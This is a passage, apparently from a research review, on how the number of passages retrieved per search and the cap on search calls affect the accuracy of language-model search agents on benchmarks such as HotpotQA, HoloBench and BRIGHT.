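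For questions with a few linked facts, K matters little once it reaches about three to five, and the quality of the results matters more. *CoSearch* (2026) found that answers were more accurate and searches fewer when results were better ranked. In McCleary and Ghawaly's tests on HotpotQA, replacing keyword search with combined search and reranking raised accuracy by 9.3 points on average, even though the agent had no limit on searches.

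K matters much more when the answer requires a long list. The HoloBench questions with 5,000 relevant tokens need about 125 passages. At three passages per search, an agent would need at least 42 searches, even if every passage were relevant and none were repeated. That is far more than these systems allow. Microsoft's agent also had its smallest lead on the part of BRIGHT with the most relevant documents per question, about seven. With Claude it scored 7.1% there, against 5.4% for keyword search. The scores are low partly because recall with K = 1 cannot go much above 14% on such questions, but this limit does not explain the narrow lead. Suresh and colleagues suggest that the agent should learn to search more widely when a question needs many documents.

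Developers also fix the limit on searches in advance, at 4, 8 or 15, for example. This limit rarely restricts agents on ordinary questions. Tessera's agent used two to three of its eight searches, and Microsoft's used fewer than five tool calls with a limit of 15 rounds. The model usually decides when to stop, so the amount of evidence adapts to the question, unlike in a single top-K search. However, the model can stop too early or too late.
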